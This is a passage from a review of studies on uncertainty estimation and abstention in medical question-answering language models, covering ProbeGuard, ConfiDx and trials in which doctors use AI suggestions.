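| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 43% | 3.26 | 3.73 | 38% | 49% |

GPT-4.1's sets grew by more than a third when a fact was missing, yet the model never chose to abstain. This supports using the output distribution as a warning even when the model's answer shows no doubt. But each version of the questions seems to have had its own calibration set, and a method that has to reach 90% coverage will produce larger sets whenever the model becomes less accurate. A hospital can't sort its notes in advance by whether a key fact is missing, and a cutoff chosen on complete notes might miss the 90% target on incomplete ones.

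GPT-4.1 often still gave the original right answer without the key fact, so abstaining would not always have been better. Human annotators judged abstaining appropriate for 38 of 49 questions with a fact removed. The Qwen models that were checked abstained on only five of those 38, and on two of the other 11. They probably abstained so rarely in part because of the prompt, which stated that exactly one option was correct and instructed models to make their best effort.

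The zero abstention rates for commercial models also need checking. None of the four OpenAI models abstained in any setting, including GPT-4.1-nano when its accuracy was close to guessing. A model that guesses should sometimes choose the abstain option, so the program may have failed to record abstentions.

Larger models weren't consistently better at abstaining. When a fact was missing, the Qwen2.5 models abstained on 9% of questions at 0.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 21% at 14 billion. The 7-billion model also abstained on 38% of complete questions, so many of its abstentions had little to do with the missing fact.

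Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an abstain option raises uncertainty more than removing information does. Part of that effect could be mechanical, because a longer list of options allows larger sets. GPT-4.1 showed the reverse pattern in the test above, where adding the abstain option raised its set size only from 1.94 to 2.05.

They also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference. But the prompt asked models to explain their reasoning and then told them to output only the option, and the scores came from a single answer token, so some models may have written no reasoning. In one of the step-by-step tests on MedQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy and set sizes are identical to four decimal places for complete and incomplete questions, which looks like a copying error. The test of Qwen's built-in reasoning mode is more direct, and there Qwen abstained slightly less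 with reasoning on.

### Removing the correct option

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and report their confidence in each answer. In the first test, the researchers warned the models that information might be missing but did not remove any information. With the strongest warning, GPT-5's accuracy went from 82.8% to 83.6% and its average confidence from 80.9% to 79.8%. The researchers treat such small changes in confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But the questions were still complete, so it was arguably correct for GPT-5's confidence to change so little.

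In the second test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that choice as right. In the table, the calibration gap is average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. Confident errors are wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence, shown as a share of all questions.

| Model | Gap: complete | Gap: option removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Confident errors: complete | Confident errors: option removed |
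|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −1.9 | 49.9 | 19.2% | 3.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 48.1 | 38.2% | 18.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.5 | 50.3 | 36.8% | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.8 | 81.4 | 15.6% | 22.2% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.9 | 76.0 | 23.8% | 49.8% | 76.0% |

(Llama's figures can't all be right, because its overall error rate is given as 79.8%, which is lower than its rate of confident errors.)

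GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors. Withholding answers below 80% confidence would have stopped about 77% of GPT-5's errors and 31% of GPT-4o's, so a model that rarely abstains can still provide a useful confidence score. On ordinary questions, though, the same rule would also withhold many of GPT-5's correct answers, because its average confidence on those questions was only about 81%.

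Token probabilities would not have helped much with GPT-4o, because they averaged 0.883 for its chosen answers, slightly above its stated confidence. Llama 3's stated confidence was 0.970, but its token probability was 0.280, barely above the 0.25 that four equally likely options would each get. The low probability might be a sign of real doubt, or Llama 3's probabilities might be this flat on every question.

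This test also differs from a case where facts about the patient are missing. The question still contained everything needed to work out the answer, and only the correct option had been removed. A model could reason correctly, fail to find its answer in the list and choose the closest one, because "insufficient information" was not literally true.

A doctor who lacks a fact will usually ask for it. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, described to Managed Healthcare Executive a framework called BODHI that encourages models to do the same. BODHI raised the rate of appropriate clarifying questions from under 8% to 97% for one model and from zero to about 74% for another. Lange's team has tested it only on written cases.

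### When every sample is wrong

Entropy is zero when every sample gives the same wrong answer, and comparing models doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how common such errors are in a system based on Qwen3-8B. The system samples eight answers to each question. If they disagree, it searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and has the model answer again, for up to eight rounds.

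On MedQA, all eight first answers agreed for 59% of questions (746), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, all eight agreed for 29% of questions, and 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement was therefore a less reliable sign of a correct answer on the harder questions, where a doctor would most want help.

The team's method, ProbeGuard, measures how agreement formed. The final vote is almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.512, because the system stops as soon as all the answers agree. The number of rounds is more informative. Answers were wrong 13.4% of the time when agreement was immediate and 58.2% when it took until round four. A score combining 34 measurements of the process had an AUROC of 0.696, only slightly better than the 0.681 for the entropy of the first eight answers, which needs no labelled data to fit.

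The process matters more for unanimous answers, where that entropy is always zero. They have no later rounds to examine, so ProbeGuard tests the reasons behind them:

1. It extracts the concluding claim from each of the eight explanations and measures how strongly the claims entail one another.
2. It has the model write search queries for evidence against the agreed answer, then retrieves documents.
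3. It has the model answer eight more times with those documents in the prompt and records the share of answers that stay the same.
4. It puts the two measures on a common scale and adds them.

The majority answer changed for 14.0% of the wrong unanimous answers and 4.2% of the right ones. Right answers were much more common, so these percentages amount to 14 wrong answers and about 27 right ones. A changed majority is therefore a reason to check the original answer, but that answer is still more likely to be right than wrong.

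Earlier tests of self-correction found that a request to revise can itself make a model switch answers, so Wang and colleagues checked for this. The same challenging instruction without documents changed no majority answers, and unrelated documents changed 1.0% of the wrong ones and 0.2% of the right ones. A neutral instruction with the real counter-evidence changed 12.0% of the wrong ones and 3.6% of the right ones. The content of the documents caused most of the changes.

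Among unanimous answers, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.685. The log-probability of the written answer did almost as well, at 0.680, without any searching, and using all three signals together gave 0.730. So the output distribution can still help detect errors when the sampled answers all agree. But over all questions, the same log-probability had an AUROC of 0.400, worse than guessing, so a user would have to separate out the unanimous answers first.

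### What the certificate guarantees

Like COIN, ProbeGuard sets a threshold with a formal guarantee. With an error limit of 15%, the true error rate among accepted answers will be at most 15%, with at least 95% confidence over the choice of calibration cases. Both guarantees hold only if new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. ProbeGuard's guarantee applies separately to unanimous answers and to answers on which agreement formed later, and the system withholds every answer on which agreement never formed.

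On MedQA, the system accepted 55.3% of the unanimous answers, or about 32% of all questions, and 9.0% of the accepted answers were wrong. At those rates, the system would accept about 413 of all 746 unanimous answers, including 37 wrong ones. It would withhold 63 wrong answers and about 270 right ones.

The 15% limit is not very demanding, because only 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong. With enough calibration data, a rule that accepted all of them would pass. Most of the withheld answers were therefore held back because the calibration sample was too small to prove that accepting them would meet the limit. When the team added 875 calibration questions, coverage rose to 89.2%. A 10% limit is a better test of the score. With the extra questions, the system accepted 21.9% of unanimous answers at that limit, with an observed error rate of 6.5%. Without them, it could not certify any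 threshold.

The guarantee again covers the average risk across accepted answers, not the risk of any single answer, and it depends heavily on the mix of cases. When Wang and colleagues pooled calibration questions from two medical sets, no threshold passed at any risk limit they tried. A hospital would need its own graded cases and would have to recalibrate as its patients changed. The search for counter-evidence is also slow, adding a median of 114 seconds per question to the 72 seconds for the first answers. The tests used only multiple-choice questions and models of about 8 billion parameters.

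### Training a model to recognise insufficient evidence

Zhou and colleagues take a different approach with ConfiDx, a set of 70-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on hospital notes. The models learn to give a diagnosis, explain it, and indicate whether the note contains enough evidence to be sure. A note counts as uncertain if it doesn't satisfy the official diagnostic criteria for the disease. The researchers created such notes by masking some of the evidence in complete ones. Half the notes in the training and test sets were incomplete.

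The best untrained model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, recognised 5.7% of the uncertain notes. After fine-tuning, the four models recognised between 59.4% and 65.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this measure accuracy, but it covers only the uncertain notes, so it excludes false alarms. The best F1 score, which includes false alarms, rose from 0.102 to 0.709. If the 65.8% and 0.709 belong to the same model, about 77% of its warnings were correct, and it wrongly flagged about 20% of complete notes.

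At those rates, a smaller share of the model's warnings would be right in a clinic where incomplete notes are less common. In the primary care survey, 13.6% of visits had missing information. If the same share of 1,000 notes lacked necessary evidence, the model would correctly flag about 90 notes and wrongly flag about 170, so about one warning in three would be right.

ConfiDx also did worse outside its training data. It recognised an average of 47% of uncertain notes for diseases it had not trained on and 50% at another hospital. Both test sets used the same masking method. If masking leaves traces in the text, a model could learn to recognise those traces rather than the missing evidence. A test on notes that were incomplete from the start would therefore be useful.

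Training probably adds less than the jump from 5.7% suggests. On published case reports, where each model received the correct diagnosis and its criteria, untrained models of the same size averaged 40% accuracy at judging whether the evidence was sufficient. Five large commercial models scored between 45% and 65%, and ConfiDx scored between 80% and 90%. However, the two sets of case reports were small, with 20 reports in one and 15 in the other.

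ConfiDx has learned to write its warning as a label, so the warning doesn't measure how the model's probabilities are spread. One note pointed mainly to acute liver failure but did not meet the criterion that the patient had no history of cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). A model could reasonably give acute liver failure a probability of 0.95, with very low entropy, and still label the evidence insufficient. Conversely, a poor model may spread its probability across many diagnoses even when the note contains everything a doctor needs. The label is itself uncertain, because the model assigns a probability to each word it writes, including "uncertain".

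### Tests with doctors

Zhou and colleagues tested ConfiDx with specialist doctors on 200 notes. The doctors made a diagnosis, ConfiDx received it and produced its own assessment, and the doctors then reconsidered. They became 10.7% better at recognizing uncertain notes and 26.3% better at explaining the uncertainty, but their diagnoses hardly improved. The doctors working alone did better than ConfiDx alone on every task.

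In the published counts, the doctors' first diagnosis was wrong in 10 of the 158 cases where ConfiDx agreed with it (6%), and in 28 of the 42 where ConfiDx disagreed (67%). Disagreement was therefore a strong sign that the doctor's first diagnosis was wrong, even though the model was less accurate than the doctors. The doctors seem to have made little use of this sign when making their final diagnosis.

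Wrong suggestions also made doctors less accurate in other experiments. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though they had earlier training in AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

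Good suggestions from a language model can help physicians diagnose patients. In a trial of 58 physicians reported by Managed Healthcare Executive, those with a language model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists. Biased lists removed much of the benefit. Less experienced physicians therefore have the most to gain from a reliable uncertainty score, because they are more likely to rely on the model and less able to spot its mistakes.

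Most of this evidence comes from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a study in which physicians received suggestions during simulated spoken consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real care. The researchers found no detectable difference between notes written by physicians with and without the chatbot's help, which is some evidence against doctors copying its output. The trial tested the chatbot as a whole, so it does not show whether an uncertainty score would have changed any decisions.

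There seems to be no published trial in live care that measures what happens to patients when doctors see a score such as entropy, or when answers scoring above a threshold are withheld. Filtering could also lead doctors to check the remaining answers less carefully. In the mammogram study, the first ten suggestions were always correct, to make the system seem credible, and a filter that removes most wrong answers might build trust in the same way.
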